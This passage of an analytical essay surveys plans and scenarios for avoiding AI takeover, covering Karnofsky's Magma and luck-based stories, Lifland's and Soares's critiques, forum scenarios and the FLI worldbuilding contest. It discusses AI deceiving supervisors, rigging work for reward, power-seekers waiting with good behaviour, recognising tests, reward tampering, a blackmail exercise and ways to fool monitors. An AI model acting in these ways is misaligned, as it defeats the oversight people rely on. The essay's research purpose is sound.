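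Karnofsky calls the risk "serious but not inevitable". He has little sympathy for anyone who puts the chance of an AI takeover in this scenario below 10 per cent or above 90. That range is very wide, but a narrow one would have been hard to defend because so much depends on facts nobody knew in 2022.

### Deploying the AI, and an agency to watch everyone else

Aligning Magma's own AI does not remove the danger from others. Karnofsky addressed this danger in a companion post on deployment and then in a shorter version, *Racing through a minefield* (2022). It describes a race in which each player wants to be ahead, but anyone who moves too fast may set off a mine that endangers them all.

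The companion post introduces an imaginary International AI Agency, which could be anything from a private non-profit to a body set up by treaty. The agency tracks the most advanced AI projects, presses them to test properly and tries to censure or shut down dangerous ones. Karnofsky mostly imagines it relying on its reputation, with governments following its recommendations because they are well argued and come from respected experts.

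Before Magma has a powerful, aligned AI, it works on safety, guards its models against theft and makes deals with competitors, perhaps including mergers. It publishes evidence about the risks but holds back information that would mainly help careless companies catch up. Once Magma has such an AI, the company and the agency use it to strengthen the world's defences and detect hostile systems. When misaligned AI is no longer much of a threat anywhere, the main worry is that people will use obedient AI to seize power.

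The plan might fail because attack is easier than defence, or because careless developers pull ahead. In that case, Karnofsky wants the agency to urge governments to suppress dangerous projects by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and the threat of military force. As a last resort, Magma might deploy an AI that it knows could be catastrophically misaligned, if the alternative were letting someone else deploy a worse one.

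Whether the Magma scenario needs exceptional coordination depends on the branch. An advisory non-profit and a few company mergers fall well short of it. A treaty-backed agency that can close laboratories in any country would require it, and military threats would replace agreement with coercion. Karnofsky also assumes that Magma and the agency are both competent and well-intentioned, and that each knows this about the other. He calls this relatively rosy and says he chose it to identify as many useful strategies as possible.

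### Lifland and his co-author put numbers on it

In their reply, Lifland and his co-author accept most of the framework but are less hopeful about several of the methods. Their most useful objection is to Karnofsky's argument that even a small increase in the chance of catching deception could make deception much less attractive. They say a supervisor also needs to know how often it misses deception and must very rarely punish honest work by mistake.

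Some invented numbers for the code-writing AI show why. Suppose an honest program earns 1 point when the supervisor approves it, and a rigged one earns 2 because it appears to perform better. Any program the supervisor condemns loses P points. If the supervisor catches one rigged program in twenty and never condemns an honest one, rigging earns on average

0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × P = 1.9 − 0.05P.

Honesty has the higher expected reward only if P is above 18. A supervisor who wrongly believed that it caught half of the rigged programs would think almost any penalty sufficient and set P far too low. Now suppose the supervisor also wrongly penalizes one honest program in twenty. The expected reward for honest work is then 0.95 − 0.05P, which is 0.95 points lower than for rigging, however large the penalty is. The objection's arithmetic seems right to me, though it assumes that the AI calculates its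 expected reward.

They were also more doubtful about debate between AIs, because human debates do not reliably favour the truth and early experiments had been discouraging. In one line of work, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Lifland doubted that rewarding plans instead of results would help much with advanced systems, since an AI can learn to write plans that merely look good. He also expected that breaking hard thinking into steps people can check would make AI less capable, and remarked that a million mediocre chess players could not combine to beat a grandmaster.

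The pair suggested that leading companies agree to deploy whichever AI turns out to be best aligned. For example, one company might start with a 10 per cent chance of producing a fully aligned AI and a rival with a 4 per cent chance. If the first company's tests go badly, its own chance may fall below 4 per cent, and it should then prefer to let the rival go ahead. Such an agreement would be safer than a race, but it depends on a company voluntarily giving up its lead, which brings the scenario closer to exceptional coordination.

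Each of them estimated the chance that Magma avoids an existential catastrophe caused by AI. The ranges show where they thought their estimates might end up after a few months of full-time work on the question.

| | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 25% | 10–50% |
| His co-author | 56% | 42–78% |

Lifland reached his figure by adding up his estimates for four routes. He gave 10 per cent to unforeseen theoretical insights and 5 per cent to each of the others: a mathematical theory of how agents work, using AI to understand a model's internals and then redirecting that model towards human values, and practical methods like Karnofsky's without a deeper theory. He expected AI assistance to matter in all the most promising routes.

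His co-author estimated a 10 to 60 per cent chance that AI would follow its developers' intentions without months of extra work. If it did not, she gave Magma an even chance of having useful AI assistants, which would raise its chance of fixing the problem from 10 per cent to between 50 and 90 per cent.

The two estimates differ partly because Lifland and his co-author used different standards for how well aligned the AI must be. Lifland was more than 95 per cent confident that Magma would eventually need an AI with thoroughly good values, while his co-author assumed for simplicity that an AI that does what its developers intend would be enough. Both estimates are also conditional on Magma being fairly careful and having at least six months, so neither is a forecast for the real world.

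Karnofsky wrote that taking the risk more seriously is likely to reduce it, but estimates by Lifland and his co-author imply that extra effort would change the odds only slightly. Lifland estimated that losing half the talent working on AI risk would reduce the chance of success by 3 per cent in relative terms, which would lower his 25 per cent estimate by less than one percentage point. His co-author estimated a relative fall of 0.4 per cent. Lifland thought that most of the variation came from how hard alignment is, which nobody controls.

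Buck Shlegeris described a similar plan, drawing heavily on Karnofsky, in *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it* (2023). He put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 per cent if companies followed the plan and deployed transformative AI within ten years. His estimate is much more optimistic than Lifland's, but he called the risk totally unacceptable and regretted having sounded so relaxed about it in his talk. He considered the plan suitable only for dire circumstances and preferred that companies slow down near the end, automating research over a decade rather than in the single year they might otherwise take.

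### Magma's methods in 2026

Developers have adopted parts of the plan, most clearly Magma's idea of demonstrating the danger to outsiders. Anthropic ran an exercise in which its AI resorted to blackmail in an invented scenario. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a member of the company's alignment-science team who said the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", especially policymakers. An exercise designed for that purpose can show that a behaviour is possible, but it isn't a reliable way to estimate how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

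Companies also monitor their systems. Anthropic uses a tool called Clio to study how people use its models while protecting users' privacy. Researchers read a model's chain of thought, as they did in the OpenAI training run described earlier. Karnofsky's 2022 list doesn't include this separately, though Lifland and his co-author mentioned it as a way to make an AI easier to supervise. It gives developers some of the legibility that Magma wanted, as long as the written reasoning continues to reflect the model's actual reasoning.

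Research on the internal states of AI models has also advanced. In November 2026 Willison reported that a language model running on his laptop could interpret model weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Magma would need a more powerful tool, one that can tell whether a capable AI is lying even when the AI has reason to hide it.

Karnofsky had joined Anthropic by August 2025, when the podcast Clearer Thinking (2025) introduced him as a member of the company's technical staff. Robert Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours and reports in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that Karnofsky thinks safety research has changed from frustrating conceptual work into engineering with measurable results. Karnofsky also argued that a company can make safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy, which would keep the alignment tax low. He has disclosed that his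 wife owns significant equity in Anthropic and some in OpenAI, which gives him a financial interest in the subject.

Karnofsky wanted Magma to ask its AI for plans that people could check before anyone acted on them. The industry has instead moved toward more autonomy, and companies now sell agents that browse the web and run code on their users' behalf.

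## Karnofsky's story of avoiding an AI takeover largely by luck

The Magma scenario needs a company that is careful, competent and at least six months ahead. In *Success without dignity* (2023), Karnofsky asked what might happen if people did much worse than that. He assumed that the communities and research fields concerned with misaligned AI hardly grow from their 2023 size, gain little influence and make no very surprising discoveries. Even then, he put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10 per cent. (The title is a play on a post by Yudkowsky about "death with dignity".)

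Karnofsky discusses only the risk of takeover and says there are others. He says the essay is "not meant to make anyone relax". He argues that extra effort matters more if the future could go many different ways than if failure were nearly certain.

### The first human-level systems

The story begins with a company training an AI roughly as developers did in 2023. The model first learns to predict huge amounts of text (pretraining). Like Magma's model, it then learns from people's scores (reinforcement learning). The result is "human-level-ish", meaning about as capable as a person but with different strengths and weaknesses. Karnofsky thinks such a system is likely, but not certain, to be dangerous by default.

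The risk depends largely on how often the AI can score better by deceiving its supervisors, and on what it learns from the scores. A model trained on so much human writing probably has the concept of doing what the supervisor hopes for. It also has the concept of fooling the supervisor, but even basic audits might make fooling people hard enough that training favours honesty. The risk is lower if people approve each step of the work instead of only the final result. Nobody knows whether capable AIs naturally develop ambitious goals.

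Karnofsky thought the models of 2023 were fairly promising in these respects, because they had a lot of pretraining and very little reinforcement learning. He could imagine them becoming transformative with a few additions, such as longer memories and the ability to delegate work to copies of themselves. But he guessed that companies would rely more on scoring final results.

The company takes a modest selection of Magma's precautions, several of them perhaps for ordinary commercial reasons, such as fear of lawsuits. It has AIs criticise each other, has people investigate a random sample of the criticisms in depth, and searches for inputs that provoke bad behaviour. It might also train the AI on its own internal states. Karnofsky earlier warned that this could lead an AI to disguise those states, but he hopes that a roughly human-level AI would not be good enough at hiding them.

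When he retold the story to 80,000 Hours in July 2025, Karnofsky explained why such simple measures might be enough. Many people would like to rule the world, but most know they can't, so they follow the rules and do useful work. An AI with some bad aims might do the same. He said that if three other AIs were watching him while somebody examined his brain, he would consider his own takeover plans pretty hopeless. He also distinguished an AI that is merely misaligned, such as one that cheats on a coding task, from one that seeks power.

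Karnofsky pointed out a weakness in this comparison in the same interview. A power-seeking AI may do best by behaving perfectly and waiting, because people will then put it in charge of more and more. The company would get useful work from such an AI, but its good behaviour would be no evidence that the next generation was safe.

### Using those systems to handle stronger ones

Once someone has a safe human-level AI, two dangers remain. Companies will build more capable systems, on which the same precautions work less well, and as the technology gets cheaper somebody careless or malicious will build one too. But AIs can now do much of the work of dealing with both. If a company ran a million copies at ten times human speed for three months, it would get

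1,000,000 × 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 million

person-years of work. These numbers are only illustrative, but Karnofsky also speaks of thousands or millions of person-years within a few months.

The same AIs could speed up research on more dangerous systems. Karnofsky answers that safety research doesn't have to keep pace for long, since one decisive success could be enough. The AIs might discover a cheap way to align much stronger systems, which companies adopt widely. They might produce such convincing evidence of danger, and help campaign so effectively, that governments set up strict standards and monitoring. Or they might become so good at finding and repairing security holes that people can contain even extremely capable AIs.

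After any of these successes, misaligned AIs would be rare compared with aligned ones. People and their aligned AIs could use this advantage in numbers to suppress the misaligned ones, which would increase the advantage.

Only the second of these routes might need exceptional coordination, and Karnofsky mentions that even there, one government with a large lead could force others to stop. That route also fits his premise least well. In a footnote he says that a monitoring regime that came from better tools for reading AI models would be much more dignified than the worlds he has in mind. He presumably thinks that human-level AIs could persuade governments where people had failed.

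### What has to go right

Karnofsky doesn't list his assumptions, but the story seems to need these eight.

| What has to happen | Luck or decision? |
|---|---|
| Training produces AIs that have no strong drive to seize power, or that cannot act on it | Luck |
| Companies score and test their AIs with reasonable care | Decision, with commercial motives helping |
| Simple checks work on AIs of about human level | Luck |
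| At least a few months pass before AIs become far more capable | Mostly luck |
| Companies assign enough of their AIs to safety work | Decision |
| That work produces a cheap alignment method, convincing evidence of danger or much better defences | Luck |
| Other companies adopt the method or the defences, or governments act on the evidence | Decision |
| Aligned AIs can contain a smaller number of misaligned ones | Luck |

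The hardest decision is probably to assign enough AIs to safety work. A company in a race has a strong reason to use them to build the next model instead, and Karnofsky says little about why it would not. Even if the company did assign them to safety, the work might go badly. One reader of a follow-up essay worried that human-level AIs could be much better at making AI more capable than at keeping it safe.

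### Luck as the default view

Karnofsky wrote that "Luck could be enough" should be the strong default, and that the burden of proof falls on people who are sure of doom. He argued that being certain of a fairly specific event, such as an AI takeover, requires strong evidence, and that assuming society responds badly does not narrow down the future very much.

He also thinks that most successful human ventures look terrible up close. People eradicated smallpox, made solar power cheap and have avoided any nuclear explosion outside tests since 1945, all despite a great deal of muddle. In 2025 he added Covid as an example. He thought much of the policy response was useless or harmful, but vaccines arrived quickly and greatly reduced the danger.

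This argument works against certainty, but it doesn't show how likely success is. A takeover is a specific event, but so is people keeping control of machines far more capable than themselves. The historical evidence also depends on which comparisons one chooses. One commenter, who agreed about the burden of proof, pointed out that the inventors of revolutionary technologies have almost never shown much foresight, citing social media and processed food. He thought a good future would need a radical improvement in how people control technology, not just the absence of a catastrophe. Karnofsky could reply that he was only estimating the chance of a takeover. But the commenter also said that specific arguments about alignment should carry far more weight than priors, which seems correct.

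Nate Soares of MIRI starts from nearly the opposite default assumption in *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects success to require clearing many technical, political and moral hurdles. He also has a specific argument for expecting dangerous AI, which Karnofsky wrote up with his help in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023).

The two men considered a model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. They supposed that it learned to predict text well enough to imitate an alignment researcher called Alice, and that about ten rounds of reinforcement learning then trained it to do her job. A perfect imitation of Alice would be safe. Karnofsky chose this gentle method as a test. If it had at least a 20 per cent chance of producing safe, powerful AI, he would think people might simply get lucky. If the chance was 10 per cent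 or less, he would think they needed a major success in something else, such as reading models' internal states.

Soares expected the method to fail. Suppose Alice has worked out what every neuron in a network does and must decide what to do next. Nobody has written about that situation, so the AI can imitate her only if it has learned general habits such as asking what the goal is, removing obstacles and keeping options open. These habits help with almost any goal, including a dangerous one. Human writing is full of them, and the AI can notice when they aren't working and correct its mistakes.

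Soares thought restraint would be much harder to learn. Alice doesn't murder strangers for their money, but a ruthless person in her position wouldn't either, because it would be a stupid risk. The AI can therefore predict what she does without learning whether she is kind. When its research later leads it to reconsider its own aims, or gives it a real chance to seize power, it may have no reliable restraint.

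Karnofsky replied that useful research might need much less of this reflection. He could imagine an AI that was "dumb in many ways" doing excellent alignment work, and he thought a realistic amount of training might teach it to avoid egregiously harmful acts. Soares was about 85 per cent confident in his argument. Karnofsky was less than 50 per cent confident in it, although he could imagine reaching 70 if he thought about it much more.

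Whether Karnofsky's default holds depends on which of these figures is right. Suppose that luck cannot be enough if Soares is correct. At 85 per cent confidence that he is, the chance of avoiding a takeover is above 10 per cent only if things go well in more than two-thirds of the remaining cases (0.10 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 0.67). That threshold falls to a third at 70 per cent confidence and a fifth at 50 per cent. The default can therefore hold if the argument for scheming is merely plausible, but not if it is really convincing. Soares would not accept two-thirds anyway, because he thinks scheming is only one of many separate ways disaster could come about.

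Neither man had much evidence. Soares said his confidence came from repeatedly imagining how training might go and looking for ways it could produce a dangerous AI. In the comments on *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, one researcher agreed that good research involves asking why you wanted something and how else to get it, and that an AI with this habit might look for loopholes in its instructions. But he gave the argument much less weight than Soares did because he considered that habit less central to research.

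A later reviewer thought that neither side had a decisive case. He worried that the imitation had to be good enough to do original research but not so good that it copied what a person might do with unlimited power, and it wasn't clear that any imitation could meet both conditions. Karnofsky had proposed that Soares should change his mind if AIs trained by roughly the methods of 2023 did really useful alignment research while still seeming silly in other ways. That test has become harder to apply because, as the reviewer noted, reinforcement learning now matters much more than it seemed to then.

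### Speed, defence and other objections

Karnofsky raises two more objections. The first is that AI might become vastly more capable so quickly that nobody ever has a safe human-level system to work with. He accepts that the human-level period could last only months, but sees no reason to think AI will probably skip it. The second is that the story is safer if the first AIs mainly increase in number than if each one becomes much smarter, and he admits in a footnote that AIs becoming much smarter seems more likely to him.

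Byrnes worries that aligned AIs might fail to stop a few misaligned ones from causing a catastrophe, even if the aligned ones greatly outnumber them. Karnofsky replies that capable people who want mass destruction appear from time to time, and none has yet managed anything on that scale. A misaligned AI also has less reason to attack if it will probably lose. In the 2025 interview he compared the situation to policing, where criminals ignore rules that bind the police but the side with most of the resources usually wins.

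Wiblin suggested three exceptions: engineered diseases, a reckless company that suddenly gets far ahead, and armies that hand weapons to AI because they fear falling behind. Karnofsky agreed that these could happen but did not expect them by default. His historical evidence is about contests between people, so it has little bearing on a rogue AI much more capable than its opponents.

Karnofsky considers each of the three main objections (Soares's argument, a sudden jump and weak defences) less than 50 per cent likely to be right. If each had exactly a 50 per cent chance, they were independent and any one of them would be fatal to his story, the chance that all three were wrong would be 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. That is only just above his threshold, which leaves little room for other risks. At 40 per cent each, the chance rises to about 22 per cent.

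Another objection from the comments is that an advanced AI might tamper with its reward signal. It might suspect that it gets rewarded for doing what its supervisor wants, but also that all that matters is the physical signal recording the reward. Even if the first explanation seems likelier, an AI that plans far ahead may find it worthwhile to test the second by tampering with the signal. The commenter conceded that an AI wouldn't bother if the first, intended explanation was much simpler, as it might be in a game of chess. The objection is also weaker for AIs that care little about the long term.

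Someone else imagined a single misaligned AI launching a self-replicating space probe that nobody could find again. The reply was that a missile could catch the probe, since the probe has to slow down before it lands and the missile doesn't. The AI would also have to build and launch the probe without anyone noticing.

### Karnofsky's odds in 2025

By 2025 Karnofsky thought society was handling AI worse than he had hoped, but he had become more optimistic about the outcome. He told 80,000 Hours that even moderate attempts at regulation had met with incredible hostility. But AI had not shot straight past human ability, as some well-known charts had suggested it would. Researchers had already had more than two years to study models that were clever enough to be informative but not to take over.

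Reinforcement learning had also gone better than he expected. He had assumed companies would give AIs goals like making money by any means, let them work for a long time and reward the results. He still considers this kind of training the best argument for expecting AIs to seek power. But companies had got surprisingly far by training on short tasks, mostly in programming, with answers they could check, and he thought they might reach very powerful AI that way. He warned that the tasks would get longer and that he was not confident the trend would last.

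According to the interview's summary, Karnofsky puts the odds of things going well at roughly 50/50 even if people remain reckless. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, is more pessimistic about a world in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. He puts the risk of takeover there at 75 per cent, compared with 7 per cent under his most ambitious plan.

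## Success scenarios written by effective altruist forum authors

Karnofsky once complained of "a big vacuum" where people ought to have realistic visions of how AI could go well, and guessed that a good one would be worth billions of dollars to donors. Marius Hobbhahn, Max Räuker, Yannick Mühlhäuser, Jasper Götting and Simon Grimm quoted him near the start of *What success looks like*, which they published in 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum. (Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them work on risks from AI.)

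Hobbhahn and colleagues sketched six scenarios in a few paragraphs each, while Karnofsky told one story at length. Hobbhahn and colleagues admit that their sketches often leave out important counterarguments. Four of the six scenarios can begin without a deal between great powers.

### Scenario 1: alignment proves easy

In the first scenario, AI models understand human values better as they improve, and they don't naturally develop a drive to gain influence. If one malfunctions, researchers can read the important parts of the model and get honest answers from it.

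The argument for taking this seriously is that powerful parties often treat weaker ones fairly well. Parents look after their children, elected governments often serve their voters, and companies often serve their customers. Democracies took centuries to build, but electoral pressure is a simple mechanism. Perhaps something equally simple would work for AI most of the time, and people could step in when it failed.

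Hobbhahn and colleagues would like this to be true but think it unlikely. A market can survive some bad companies, whereas a single misaligned AI could be disastrous. Hobbhahn and colleagues also don't mention that voters and customers have some power, because they can remove a government or leave a company. This weakens the analogies, since an AI that no longer needed people would face no such pressure. Parental care is the best comparison because it doesn't depend on what the child can do in return, but it took millions of years to evolve.

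### Scenario 2: many safeguards work together

The second scenario is the closest of the six to muddling through. Within ten years of the first transformative AI, several international companies have deployed powerful systems. Once the effects on society become clear, governments make safety a priority and give the companies incentives to do the same. The companies test their models on large sets of alignment problems, employ red teams (people who attack a system to find its faults) and install off switches in hardware and software.

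Now and then a model gets past several of the tests by deception, but a red team notices. Because people add and improve safeguards faster than any AI learns to get around them, they never lose control.

Some invented numbers show both the appeal of this and the danger. Suppose a deceptive model has to pass four independent tests, and each test catches it 70 per cent of the time. Its chance of passing all four is

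0.3⁴ = 0.0081,

or less than 1 per cent. Now suppose that one deceptive model in twenty can recognise any test and behave well until it ends. The chance that a deceptive model gets through becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0081 ≈ 0.058,

which is about seven times as high. A fifth test of the same kind would barely reduce it.

Hobbhahn and colleagues list three ways the scenario could fail. The safeguards might not keep up with more intelligent systems, several AIs might cooperate to fool them, or somebody might deliberately use an AI to do harm. The first is probably the greatest risk, because governments in this scenario react only after transformative AI has visibly changed society. If superintelligence followed transformative AI within about a year, which Hobbhahn and colleagues call a fast takeoff, regulators would have no time to fine-tune anything.

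### Scenario 3: an accident brings regulation

In the third scenario, companies use AI for voice assistants, supply chains and driverless cars by 2040. The public cares little about AI safety, and alignment is still difficult, so many companies ignore any problem that doesn't make their products worse.

Then an advanced system at a leading quantitative finance firm finds a loophole and makes trades that earn an extraordinary amount of money and crash the stock market. The resulting recession destroys hundreds of millions of jobs and causes humanitarian crises in poorer countries. Safety advocates use the public anger to win strict rules. The rules let companies use AI above a certain level of capability only within a global framework and after intensive vetting, and they ban the use of advanced AI for weapons or financial trading. Development slows, money and talent flow into alignment research,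 and researchers use the extra time to find much better methods.

The authors based this scenario on nuclear power, which is more heavily regulated and less used than it might have been because of several accidents. They call the scenario somewhat unlikely but still more likely than the first two. Their main doubt is whether governments could jointly regulate something so useful and broad.

One commenter objected that governments will notice AI as it becomes more powerful, even without an accident, and that attention doesn't guarantee a sensible response. If one state caused a catastrophe, others might just blame that state and fix the particular vulnerability. Even strong regulation would probably restrict how companies deploy AI rather than how they develop it, and only in the field where the accident happened.

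The objection fits the scenario well. A ban on AI trading is the kind of narrow rule the commenter expected, and vetting a system before companies may use it does not stop a developer from training a more capable one and running it internally. The rules might still slow development by making new models less profitable. But if the main danger is a system escaping before release, most of the rules apply too late.

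The global framework also makes the scenario a borderline case. A framework that binds rival states would require exceptional coordination. Separate national laws would not, but developers could move to wherever the laws are weakest.

### Scenario 4: the first powerful AI happens to be aligned

The fourth scenario assumes that alignment research produces no breakthroughs and that developers build transformative AI anyway. By luck, the first such system is fairly well aligned. It works out what its operators want and mostly considers plans they would endorse. Safety researchers persuade the operators to have it develop reliable alignment methods for later systems. These methods add very little burden, so most developers adopt them voluntarily, and governments and companies cooperate to enforce them on the rest.

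This scenario differs from the first because alignment is still hard for everybody else. If each of three projects independently has a 30 per cent chance of getting an aligned AI by luck, the chance that all three do is 0.3³, or under 3 per cent. One lucky result therefore helps only if the operators can turn it into a method that others adopt before a rival deploys a misaligned AI. The authors consider the scenario unlikely because it needs both the luck and a successful strategy for preventing every deployment of a misaligned system.

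It is also unclear how the operators would know they had been lucky, since a scheming AI would also appear to follow their intentions and would readily design the alignment methods for its successors. If the operators trust the system without being able to check it, the outcome doesn't depend on what they believe. Karnofsky's story of success by luck is stronger on this point because his companies at least have AIs check each other.

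### Scenarios 5 and 6: a great-power deal, or one dominant project

The fifth scenario depends on exceptional coordination by definition. During the 2020s, lethal AI failures and autonomous weapons alarm both China and the West, while computer scientists come to agree that alignment is a real problem. A few great powers then agree to prevent hasty or secret AI development, with inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The restrictions last until international research projects produce an aligned AI. According to the authors, this works only if all the relevant powers are very willing to cooperate and can together restrain anyone who isn't.

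The sixth scenario is an Apollo Project for AI. Transformative AI turns out to need more computing power than private companies can afford, so states take over the largest programmes. One government gets far enough ahead to spend heavily on safety. It offers other countries access to its technology and some political compromises if they stop their own projects. Most accept because they expect to lose the race anyway, and economic pressure makes refusal very costly for the others.

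The leader doesn't need to have built transformative AI by then, as long as everyone agrees that it is ahead. This reliance on an acknowledged leader is the weakest part of the scenario. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out that technological leadership is hard to judge, that many countries want it, and that a government with a real lead might use it badly.

They left out a seventh kind of story because they thought it might damage the reputation of effective altruism. The discussion suggests that this story involved a pivotal act. A commenter regretted the omission and said people should not assume that every pivotal act has to be frightening.

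### The catalysts and the stories they serve

The authors match their catalysts to the scenarios as follows.

| Scenario | Catalysts | Needs exceptional coordination? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alignment is easy | Fast technical progress | No |
| 2. Many safeguards | Benchmarks, fire alarms, auditing firms, red teams, contingency plans, safety norms, bounties, security clearances, whistleblower protection, transparency rules | No |
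| 3. Accident and regulation | Lobbying, publicity, field building, auditing firms, red teams, benchmarks | Possibly |
| 4. Alignment by chance | International treaties, domestic laws, favouring safer technologies | Possibly, to enforce the method |
| 5. US–China cooperation | International treaties, control of computing power, diplomacy | Yes |
| 6. Apollo Project | Diplomacy, security clearances, red teams, domestic laws | Partly, under economic pressure |

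Only red teams appear in three of the lists. Benchmarks and auditing firms both help in the second and third scenarios, so they are good choices for someone who expects neither a treaty nor easy alignment. Treaties belong to the second half of the scenario about luck, when every developer has to adopt the new method.

Several of the catalysts are modeled on older institutions. With a fire alarm, people must respond once a preset threshold is crossed, such as an AI suddenly buying large amounts of resources. Contingency plans are modeled on military war plans, which specify in advance whom to inform and which units to activate. Auditing firms would check AI companies as accountants check company finances. This might suit a fast-moving field better than government inspection, although auditors can have conflicts of interest.

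Hobbhahn and colleagues also describe the drawbacks of other measures. Countries may relax domestic safety laws to help their own companies. An international fund that owned shares in AI companies would give every member a stake in a good outcome, but it might also make members less willing to support expensive safety rules. Bounties for finding faults do little good if outsiders can't see the system's code. They thought a ban on transformative AI was extraordinarily unlikely to succeed, though narrower bans might set a useful precedent.

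### Whether the success would last

One reader said that a stable failure is easy to picture, because human extinction would probably be permanent, but that a stable success is much harder to picture. Aligning one AI doesn't stop somebody else from building a misaligned one, and an aligned AI strong enough to prevent that would have a worrying amount of power. People might also think they had succeeded when their AI only seemed aligned.

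The authors' reply was the comparison with nuclear weapons mentioned earlier. Real stability would probably need either controls strict enough to stop all but one actor from building such an AI, or enough trust for rivals to build one together. Either would require exceptional coordination or a dominant power, so on this view a scenario without them can reach safety but can't guarantee that it lasts.

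Another commenter thought that was good enough, because AI needs to stay aligned for only 50 to 100 years and people can deal with later problems when they arrive. The reply was that bad outcomes may well be avoidable in an unstable world, but that it would be better to reduce the risk beforehand. The same commenter's moderately optimistic forecast included wars that kill millions or tens of millions of people.

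### The argument that someone will need a plan

A LessWrong post with almost the same title objects to relying on partial fixes. Its author observes that people usually justify safety work with a story of failure. For example, they work on cybersecurity because a thief might steal a model, or study models' internals because nobody understands how models reason. Each project makes sense by itself, but nobody has shown that together they would lead to success.

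The author thinks that if humanity succeeds, it will probably be because somebody had a plan and others followed it. Aiming for success may be more efficient than trying to prevent failure, because people need to complete only one path to success but have to avoid every path to failure. Thinking about success also raises questions that are easy to miss in stories about failure. One is which values developers should choose if they could align an AI to any values at all. Another is whether a world full of extremely competent artificial agents would be safe for humans if developers could read an AI's reasoning perfectly.

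The contrast between many failures and one success is less helpful than it sounds, because a path to success is just a path on which none of the possible failures happens. The argument about hidden questions is better. In the second scenario, for example, each company might have excellent safeguards, but nobody might have decided what to do when a safe but much more capable system was ready.

The post doesn't prove that success requires one plan that everyone shares. Karnofsky's argument about luck directly challenges that idea, and the post offers no historical evidence against his argument. Its three examples of success differ greatly in how much agreement they need. They are a way for AIs to build more capable successors that reliably stay aligned, speeding up the uses of AI that help people forecast and coordinate, and a permanent halt, which the author calls a meagre success but perhaps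 the least bad one available.

### The worldbuilding contest

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, held a contest for visions of a good future, seeking both policy ideas and hopeful stories. *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes* fixed the main facts about the world of 2045. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people in all areas, has existed for at least five years. AI is transforming one sector after another, while India, Africa and South America are rising. The United States, the European Union and China keep an uneasy balance of power, and there has been no major war or global catastrophe.

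According to the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page, 144 teams from 44 countries took part. Entrants wrote a timeline from 2022 to 2045, two short stories and answers to a list of questions, and added a piece of art, music or video. In one answer, they had to explain in fewer than 250 words how their world had kept AGI safe.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, warned in the comments on the announcement that entrants would set the background facts to "easy mode". In a similar contest about Covid in January 2020, he argued, writers would have made the virus less infectious and the vaccines better, and a government that relied on their stories might have imposed lockdowns that did damage but were too weak to stop the disease. He wanted entrants to start from a realistic world and describe actions, however difficult, that would improve it. The organisers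 agreed that success through people's choices was more interesting than success through luck.

Other commenters thought the contest's rules were contradictory, because they expected AGI to lead to superintelligence within a couple of years and end the familiar balance of power. An organiser replied that a rapid takeoff was not guaranteed and that the contest deliberately changed one thing at a time.

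The winning entry, "To Light" by Mako Yass, relies on a test that reveals an AI's predictions. Researchers learn to decode how the AI stores its knowledge, then question it without its detecting this. For example, they ask whether anything like a human would still be walking around in 100 years if the AI had free access to the internet. Yass told the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Imagine a World* that a frightening answer could push countries into a global alliance to build safe AI.

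In an appendix to the entry, Yass explained how an AI might defeat the test. It could build a large "mask brain" that sincerely means well, with a small hidden part that takes over once nobody is checking. He didn't know how to prevent this. But his plan only requires the test to catch a dangerous AI once, convincingly enough to scare governments, not to certify that an AI is safe.

Seven Cambridge researchers shared second place with "Core Central", in which early scares about runaway AI lead to a surge of safety research. Developers base AGI on the structure of the human brain and use "intent analysis" to see how a system plans to reach its goals. An organisation of 10,000 people, working with parts of the AI, watches for any component that drifts from human interests. John Burden, one of the team, acknowledged to the Future of Life Institute that nobody yet knows how to do intent analysis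 and that an AI might get past it by deceiving itself. He also said that the organisation could only preserve alignment, not create it.

In "Peace Through Prophecy", another second-place entry, governments first learn to make wiser decisions by using prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, and new kinds of voting. Other countries copy these reforms to keep up economically. Summarising his team's story in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, Wagner wrote that this more capable civilisation then recognises the danger of misalignment and coordinates internationally on a plan. He later admitted that he had made things easy for himself by making the reforms look effortless.

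"Hall of Mirrors", which won a third prize, doesn't rely on the wide international cooperation that brings safety in these three entries. High computing costs and poor funding slow AI down, and DeepMind keeps the only AGI under strict quarantine, where it mainly writes music and a few books. Michael Vassar, its main author, told the Future of Life Institute that it was "extremely contrived" for people to handle even this one system carefully enough. He hoped AGI would actually arrive much later than in his story.

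The contest rules required peace and a balance of power, which pushed entrants towards writing about cooperation, so the winners are not a fair sample of what people find plausible. Still, none of these four entries gives an alignment method that its authors could defend in detail. Wagner noticed that many of the other entrants, who wrote gloomily about climate change and giant corporations, hadn't realised that alignment was difficult.

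### What has changed since 2022

The sixth scenario's assumptions have held up worst. In it, states take over because private companies can't afford the computing power, but *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes AI as the core strategy of many of the world's largest companies, which invest hundreds of billions of dollars in it each year. A government could still take control of these projects, but not for lack of private money. This spending also undermines "Hall of Mirrors", where AGI stays rare partly because it is poorly funded.

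There may also be less time than the third scenario allows. Its accident happens in or after 2040, and the alignment research comes after that. By March 2025, Aguirre thought AI systems were already beginning to match or exceed people across many cognitive domains. An accident would have to happen much earlier to be useful, and governments would have to respond faster.

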